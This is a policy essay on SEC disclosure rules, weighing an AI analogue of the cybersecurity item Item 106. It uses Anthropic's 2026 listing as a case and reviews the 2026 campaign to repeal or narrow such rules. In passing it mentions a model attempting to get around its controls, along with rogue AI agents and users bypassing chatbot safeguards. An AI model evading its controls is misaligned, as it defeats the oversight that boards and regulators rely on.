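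Item 106 is flexible enough to cover only some AI risks. It defines a cybersecurity threat as a potential unauthorized occurrence on or through the company's information systems that could harm those systems or the information in them. Phishing attacks that use AI to write convincing emails fit that definition, and Sherman and Lewin note that companies already warn investors about them. The definition doesn't cover a chatbot that gives customers bad advice while running as the company authorized. Item 407(h), on the board's role in overseeing risk generally, looks like a better place for the oversight disclosure, but it was not among the four items.

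The committee also asked for guidance, although *The devil of proposed SEC AI disclosure rule is in the details* (Schuman, 2025) calls the recommendation a proposed rule. Guidance can explain how existing duties apply to AI but cannot create binding new ones. In this respect, the recommendation is closer to the SEC's 2011 and 2018 cybersecurity guidance than to its 2023 rule.

Guidance might still change what companies do. Lawyers told Schuman that the proposal would technically add no reporting requirements. They thought its purpose was to make executives review their uses of AI, which might uncover material problems nobody had noticed.

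### The commissioners' replies

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins told the committee that investors could rely on the SEC's "current principles-based rules", which require companies to disclose material information but do not list every subject. He said the SEC should resist writing detailed requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025), Atkins believes the rules already require companies to report AI when it is material.

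Commissioner Mark Uyeda was somewhat warmer. In *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, he called the use of existing items pragmatic but doubted that companies could define AI consistently or separate its effects from those of ordinary business. He thought investors might learn little from oversight disclosures where responsibilities are "diffuse or still evolving", and warned against using securities law as a backdoor way to regulate AI. He also argued that investors who dislike a company's governance, including its directors' expertise, can decline to invest. But investors can make that choice only if they can find out what the governance is. Uyeda accepts that federal law should make companies describe it, so the disagreement is about how much detail they should have to give.

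The obvious reply to Atkins is that companies made the disclosures the committee complained about under the existing rules. The committee called companies' statements about AI "inconsistent and difficult to compare", in a passage that the company Indemnify AI (2026) quoted in a letter to the SEC. The SEC's staff also seem to have found the statements lacking in detail, as Strauss and colleagues report that staff letters consistently asked companies for more specific information about AI.

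Peirce questioned whether this variety is a problem, since companies use AI in different ways. That justifies different disclosures from a bank and an airline, but not from two banks with similar lending models, whose accounts investors should be able to compare. A detailed rule could also fail if it made disclosures easier to compare but companies all gave the same vague descriptions.

Indemnify AI wants companies to publish a dollar estimate of their AI risk instead. It admits in its letter that audit firms are still developing guidance on how to calculate one, and estimates made by different methods would not be comparable either. A dollar figure would also reveal nothing about the board. Atkins's argument is strongest for AI's effects on profits, which Item 303 already covers when they are material, and weaker for board oversight, which the existing rules cover only in general terms.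 Crowell & Moring expected that the SEC, which would soon have three Republican commissioners and no Democrats, would not act on the recommendation.

### What an AI version of Item 106(c) would require

If the SEC copied its cybersecurity rule and replaced "cybersecurity threats" with "AI" in Item 106(c)(1), the paragraph on boards, a company would have to describe its board's oversight of risks from AI. It would also have to name any committee or subcommittee responsible for that oversight and explain how the board or committee learns about the risks.

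Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became a public company in November 2026 and makes a useful test. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's filing, names two members of the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Item 106 applies to annual reports, so Anthropic has not yet had to write even the cybersecurity version. For AI, it might write something like this invented example:

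> The safety and risk committee oversees risks from AI. Management regularly briefs the committee on model testing and incidents, and the committee reports to the full board.

That would probably be enough to comply. Investors would learn which committee oversees AI, but not how often it meets, because the SEC dropped the requirement to disclose frequency from the cybersecurity rule. They also wouldn't learn whether the committee sees test results before a release or can stop the release.

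At a company like Anthropic, the power to stop a release is probably the most important of these. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit mandate to leave such decisions to the board. The AI version of Item 106(c)(1) would not necessarily fill this gap, because it would require companies to disclose who monitors a risk but not who decides what to do about it. An extra sentence requiring developers to identify who can delay or halt a release would be more useful than anything copied from the cybersecurity rule.

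Even with that disclosure, Anthropic's shareholders could do little in response except buy or sell shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, a special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors.

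### Defining AI

Companies can tell roughly which events to consider from the cybersecurity rule's definition of a threat. What counts as AI is less clear. Schuman notes that AI dates back to the 1950s and exists in some form in almost all business software. The Investor Advisory Committee suggested letting each company write its own definition or borrow one, for example from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

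If companies write their own definitions of AI, their disclosures may remain hard to compare. One bank might count the statistical model it has used for years to score loans, while another counts only chatbots and other generative AI. The first would appear to use more AI even if the two banks ran identical software. Publishing the definitions would at least let investors see why the disclosures differed. A standard definition would make comparison easier, but a broad one would include routine software and a narrow one might soon be out of date.

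Strauss and colleagues partly avoid the problem by starting from the damage, but the company must still decide whether AI caused it, which can be difficult when an employee made a bad decision on a model's advice.

Anthropic presents a different difficulty. AI is its whole business, so "risks from AI" could include lawsuits, competitors and the price of computing power. Describing how the board oversees all of these would amount to describing how it oversees the company. The SEC would have to specify which risks it meant, such as dangerous misuse of a model or a failure of the company's safety testing.

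### Harm to investors and harm to everyone else

Investors and the public do not always need to know about the same risks. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) observes that the prospectus covers catastrophic risk, job losses and rogue AI agents, but treats them as possible costs to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI only once and does not mention the loss of skills that can follow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

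This is partly how the materiality test works. Harm to outsiders usually becomes material because it could lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If a product failure cost outsiders $50 million and Anthropic had to pay all of it, the payment would equal about 0.3 percent of that revenue. The dollar amount alone probably would not make the failure material, but damage to the company's reputation for safety could.

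Very large disasters pose the opposite problem. Courts weigh an event's probability against its size, so even an unlikely catastrophe can be material. But shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, so a disaster that bankrupts the company costs them the same on their shares whether or not it also kills thousands of people. Disclosure aimed at investors therefore gives the company a reason to mention such a disaster, but little reason to describe how bad it could be for everyone else.

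The SEC left the word "material" out of the board's part of Item 106(c), reasoning that a board's decision to oversee a risk is itself material to investors. An AI version could do the same and cover risks that were not themselves material, but it would have to specify who must be at risk. The cybersecurity rule covers harm to the company's own systems and information, while "risks from AI" could mean risks to anyone. If the SEC included risks to the public that did not affect investors, Uyeda's warning about backdoor regulation would be much stronger.

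Chakravorti would put this information in a separate "Public Risk Statement", where a company would explain who supervises its AI and whether they have enough time, information and power to reject its decisions. The idea is a reasonable fit for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. Most companies that use AI have no such duty. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) also reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its public benefit.

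### Developers that are not public companies

When Strauss and colleagues published their proposal, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a public company, so their rules would not have covered two of the most important AI developers. They blamed the JOBS Act of 2012, which made it easier for large companies to stay private. Before the act, a company had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders. The act raised that threshold to 2,000, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of income or wealth. Employees paid in stock do not count, and a fund with many investors can count as one shareholder.

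The proposal would count the investors behind such funds and narrow the exemption for employees. It would also make companies register once they had raised a certain amount privately, such as $1 billion. This would cover developers much earlier, but it would impose the same duties on large private companies that have nothing to do with AI. Congress could find that hard to justify if its only aim was to learn about AI oversight.

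Anthropic's listing has since narrowed the gap. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that investors' questions would bring out much more information, partly because the company wants their trust. But a company that lists voluntarily chooses when to accept disclosure duties, and it may develop several generations of powerful models first.

Information about how boards oversee AI can also come from outside securities law. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general as part of its restructuring. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum gives the company's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework otherwise leaves the decision to the chief executive or a delegate. The public therefore has a clearer account of who can stop a release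 at OpenAI than Anthropic's investors get from its prospectus.

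## 2026: the campaign to repeal the cybersecurity rule, and the evidence on how it has worked

Item 106 and Item 1.05 remain in force as of December 2026, and the SEC does not appear to have proposed changing either. But it spent much of the year proposing to cut other disclosure rules, and five financial trade associations asked it to repeal these two. Several of their arguments would apply to any rule about a single risk, including one about AI.

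### The review of Regulation S-K

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins opened a review of all of Regulation S-K on January 13, 2026. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he said the regulation had grown enormously since 1982 and asked the public how to cut the immaterial parts. He said the information worth keeping is what a reasonable investor would consider important in "an investment or voting decision". The reference to voting helps the case for disclosures about boards, since shareholders elect directors.

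The associations replied on April 10. They were the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute, the Independent Community Bankers of America, the Institute of International Bankers and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents securities firms and asset managers. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K (File No. CLL-15)* (2026), they asked the SEC to rescind both items. They had already petitioned against Item 1.05 in May 2025.

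### Too much weight on one risk

Their main argument is that Item 106 puts "outsized weight on one risk type". Other items of Regulation S-K already require companies to disclose material facts about their business, lawsuits, risks, finances and governance. They argue that a separate item makes cybersecurity risk more prominent than risks that may matter more to a particular company, and separates it from the business problems it can make worse.

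In support, the associations point out that Atkins refused in December 2025 to require specific AI disclosures, and they want cybersecurity treated the same way. Supporters of an AI rule argue that AI should have a rule because cybersecurity has one. Both sides think the SEC should treat the two risks alike, but that doesn't settle whether each should have its own disclosure item or neither should.

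The objection is at least as strong for AI at companies that only use it. A bank's lending model affects its credit losses and its exposure to discrimination lawsuits, and a separate AI section could split up the discussion of those effects. The objection is weaker for a company that develops AI, where the risk is central to the business.

Regulation S-K already has a separate item on market risk, such as losses from changes in interest rates or exchange rates, and it requires numbers as well as description. SIFMA and the others therefore go too far in claiming that the regulation requires this level of detail only for cybersecurity. It matters more whether the general items were producing good enough information about cybersecurity. Before 2023, the SEC's staff found that disclosures varied widely and were hard to locate.

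That finding is the best reason to keep Item 106. Commissioner Lizárraga welcomed the rule because it would give investors more consistent information. The associations want to return to the general items and the guidance of 2011 and 2018, but they barely explain why doing so would produce more consistent disclosures than it did before.

### Security and duplicate reporting

The associations also argue that Item 106 helps attackers. Many companies disclose which officers handle particular cyber risks, and a criminal could use that information to impersonate one of them in a phishing email. Descriptions of how a company supervises its suppliers might point to weaknesses there.

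These objections concern management's processes much more than the board. An attacker gains little from learning that the audit committee hears from the security chief. An attacker would also gain little from a paragraph on how a board oversees AI, so the security argument gives little reason to oppose one.

A more serious objection to incident reports is that Item 1.05 may require a company to announce an attack while it is still trying to stop it. The associations say criminals have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay a ransom, and that insurers may use an early filing to deny coverage. They also say the process for getting a delay from the US Attorney General is too narrow and complex, and especially hard for small companies to manage during an attack.

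Most AI failures involve no intruder who could exploit a public disclosure. If a bank discloses that its model misprices loans, the disclosure doesn't add to the harm. But if users discovered how to get past a chatbot's safeguards, a public report filed before the developer had fixed the problem could encourage others to try. An AI version of Item 1.05 would need to let companies omit such details, and perhaps give them broader grounds for delay.

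Banks have a stronger case than most companies that the rule duplicates other requirements. According to SIFMA, financial institutions face at least ten separate federal requirements to report cyber incidents confidentially. Those reports help the authorities respond, but investors don't see them. AI developers have no equivalent of bank examiners, so an AI rule would overlap less with existing requirements.

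### What companies have disclosed

The associations claim that companies' Item 106 disclosures have become similar in how they describe committees, reporting lines and responses to incidents. They think companies may be copying their peers and even changing their internal processes to suit the rule. If so, the item has affected how companies behave but given investors little information about how they differ.

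The associations' complaint that the descriptions are interchangeable is plausible, particularly for boards, since the SEC dropped the requirement to say how often they discuss cybersecurity. But the associations give no sample of filings and no measure of how similar they are, and their members want the rule repealed. The complaint also weakens their warning about attackers, because the more interchangeable the descriptions are, the less a criminal can learn from any one of them.

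Similar wording would not prove that Item 106 caused the similarity, either. The SEC had already told companies to avoid generic cybersecurity disclosure in 2018, five years before the item existed, in guidance that the associations quote. Some of the similarity may also be accurate, because many boards do give cybersecurity oversight to the same kind of committee. A reader can't tell from the filings whether two boards that use the same words do equally good work. Finding out would take evidence from inside companies, such as board minutes or interviews.

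The letter's figures on incident reports are more definite, though still rough. Some companies had used Item 1.05 for attacks they had not judged material, or that they expected to have no material effect. In May 2024 the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings reminded them that the item was only for material incidents. Companies then filed about 50 cyber-related reports under Item 8.01, an older, more general item without Item 1.05's deadline. Their filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half in 2025.

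The associations conclude that companies can manage without Item 1.05. The figures are at least as consistent with companies having stopped using it for minor incidents after the SEC told them to, which would make the remaining reports more informative. Before repealing Item 1.05, the SEC would need to know how many material attacks companies would have announced promptly without a deadline, and the count doesn't show that.

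The early confusion is still a reason to be cautious about a similar rule for AI. Companies had trouble deciding which cyberattacks to report even though they had a definition to work from. AI incidents would be harder to define, and cautious lawyers might again lead companies to report too much.

AI disclosures give a rough idea of how much companies say about board oversight when no rule requires it. The Investor Advisory Committee cited figures showing that about four times as many S&P 500 companies considered AI a material risk as disclosed anything about how their boards oversaw it. The gap may have narrowed since. For cybersecurity, Item 106 at least requires every company to say something about board oversight, even if what it says is bland.

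### Narrowing the item instead

If the SEC keeps Item 106, the associations want companies to disclose only how they fit cyber risk into their strategy and overall risk management and how their boards oversee that risk, and only where this information is material. That change would remove most of the detail about managers and processes.

So even the rule's opponents would accept a description of board oversight as a compromise. An AI version limited to the same two subjects would avoid many of their objections, including most of their objection about security. Limiting it to material information would weaken it, however, because a company that said nothing could have a board that ignored AI or could have decided that the subject was immaterial.

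The associations also want a narrower definition of an incident. The current definition covers an unauthorized event that "jeopardizes" a company's systems or information. They would require actual harm and a material disruption, as banking regulators do. That could suit AI outages, but it would miss some of the events that matter most at an AI developer. A safety test that reveals a dangerous ability, or a model's failed attempt to get around its controls, may cause no disruption.

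In 2023, Commissioner Mark Uyeda complained that the cybersecurity rules would "swing a hammer at the current regime" by creating duties that existed for no other topic. He has since proposed something milder than repeal, which is to streamline Item 106 and simplify the descriptions it requires, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. Streamlining would not necessarily help investors, since the SEC already cut some of the most informative details in 2023.

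### The SEC's other proposals

The associations' letter has no legal effect by itself. To repeal Item 106, the SEC would have to publish a proposal, take comments and vote again. Its main proposals on company disclosure in 2026 concern other subjects. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would amend six items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 106.

A proposal from May could still affect what companies say about AI. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would let most public companies follow the lighter disclosure requirements now reserved for smaller and newer ones. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026), about 81 percent of companies would qualify, compared with 52 percent in the corresponding category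 today. The full requirements would apply only to companies that had been filing reports for five years and had at least $2 billion of shares held by outside investors.

Gibson Dunn's list of the lighter duties includes an exemption from describing risk factors under Item 105, but no relief from Item 106. The SEC also gave smaller companies no exemption from Item 106 in 2023. The Item 105 exemption undercuts the associations' argument, because Item 105 is one of the general items they expect to replace Item 106. If the SEC adopted the May proposal and also repealed Item 106, most companies would not have to comply with either item. The law against misleading investors and the general duty to describe the board's role in overseeing risk would still apply.

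The five-year wait would apply to companies of any size. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, could therefore use the lighter rules until late 2031 and would not have to describe AI risks in a risk factor section of its annual report. That would be odd for a company whose risks interest so many outsiders. Anthropic might describe them anyway. Gibson Dunn notes that many smaller companies volunteer risk factors because the disclosures may help in a lawsuit.

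### The test the SEC applied to climate disclosure

The SEC's May 2026 proposal to rescind its climate disclosure rules is the clearest guide to how it would judge an AI rule. The SEC adopted the climate rules, which never took effect, by three votes to two in March 2024, suspended them a month later when opponents sued, and stopped defending them in 2025.

Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes Atkins as saying that a disclosure duty should fall within the SEC's legal authority, be guided by materiality, "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior", and have benefits that justify its costs.

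Cost would be the strongest point in favor of an AI oversight item. In *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the SEC cited estimates that the climate rules would cost each company from less than $197,000 to more than $739,000 a year. Those rules covered greenhouse gas emissions and the financial effects of severe weather, among other topics. A paragraph about the board would cost far less, although a company might spend more on changing its oversight to have something to describe.

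The SEC defined material information more narrowly than Atkins had in January, mentioning decisions to buy or sell shares but not voting. It also cited its own 1975 finding that investors interested in social disclosures would use them more for voting than for investing. If the SEC applies the narrower definition to AI, it will exclude voting, which is one of the main uses of information about boards.

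The condition about corporate behavior is the hardest to meet. The climate rules required companies to describe the board's oversight of climate risk whether or not the risk was material, much as Item 106(c) does for cybersecurity. The SEC objected that this requirement overlapped with the existing duty to describe the board's role in risk oversight. It also predicted that the rules as a whole would lead companies to devote significant board and staff time to climate, and argued that corporate management is mainly a matter for state law.

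All of this could be said of Item 106(c) and of an AI version of it, though the SEC did not draw that conclusion. In a footnote, it listed specialized disclosures that it still requires, for example from oil and gas companies, and distinguished them from the climate rules because they do not focus on one type of risk. It did not mention Item 106, which focuses on cybersecurity risk.

Taken literally, the condition would rule out many disclosure requirements, because companies tend to change whatever they must describe, as the NACD pointed out in 2022. But the SEC also quoted a more moderate position from 1975, that disclosure may have "some indirect effect on corporate conduct" but the SEC may not require it solely for that purpose. An AI oversight item could satisfy the 1975 position if investors needed the information to judge a company's prospects. Requiring companies to disclose board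 expertise would be harder to justify, because some of its supporters openly want it to change who sits on boards.

The SEC's legal authority to require disclosure of directors' AI experience is less certain. The agency now argues that new disclosures must resemble the subjects Congress listed in the securities laws, such as a company's business, finances, directors and management. It cited a 2024 appeals court decision that struck down Nasdaq rules on disclosing directors' race, gender and sexual orientation. Experience with AI is much closer than those traits to the business background that companies already describe. But the SEC also counted Congress's failure to pass climate disclosure bills against the climate rules, and an opponent could make the same argument about its failure to pass the Cybersecurity Disclosure Act. A statute would remove the doubt, as one did for disclosure about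 the audit committee's financial expert.

The SEC would have to explain a repeal of Item 106 more fully than a repeal of the climate rules. When an agency reverses a policy, it must consider whether people have come to rely on that policy. The SEC could dismiss that concern for the climate rules because they never took effect, but companies have filed Item 106 disclosures for three years.

### Shareholder votes on AI

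Without a disclosure rule, shareholders can still ask a company to report on AI. Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough put a proposal to a vote in the company's proxy statement. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, used the rule to ask Apple for a report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal failed with 37.5 percent of the vote. Such votes are usually advisory, but a board can hardly ignore a request backed by more than a third of the shares voted.

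On September 16, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind its rule on shareholder proposals, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. The SEC also suggested that the rule may have discouraged states from writing their own. Without it, state law and each company's governing documents would determine whether shareholders could put proposals to a vote.

No state currently requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Apple's management could have left out the AFL-CIO's request unless a state or the company's own documents required its inclusion. More than a dozen state treasurers objected that the changes would reduce transparency and accountability. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that experts think a lawsuit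 could pause the repeal. It also reports a warning that states might compete to offer the weakest shareholder rights.

The SEC also wants to end Notices of Exempt Solicitation, which large shareholders file when they urge other shareholders to vote a certain way. A pension fund that supported an AI proposal would no longer be able to file one with the SEC, though it could still publish its views elsewhere.

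These proposals weaken one of the SEC's arguments against the climate rules. The SEC expected investors to demand the information they want and companies to supply it voluntarily, and shareholder proposals are one of the few ways to make that demand in public. Investors could still vote against directors or send out their own proxy materials, which is expensive. The largest asset managers can also ask about AI oversight in private meetings, but other shareholders may never hear the answers.
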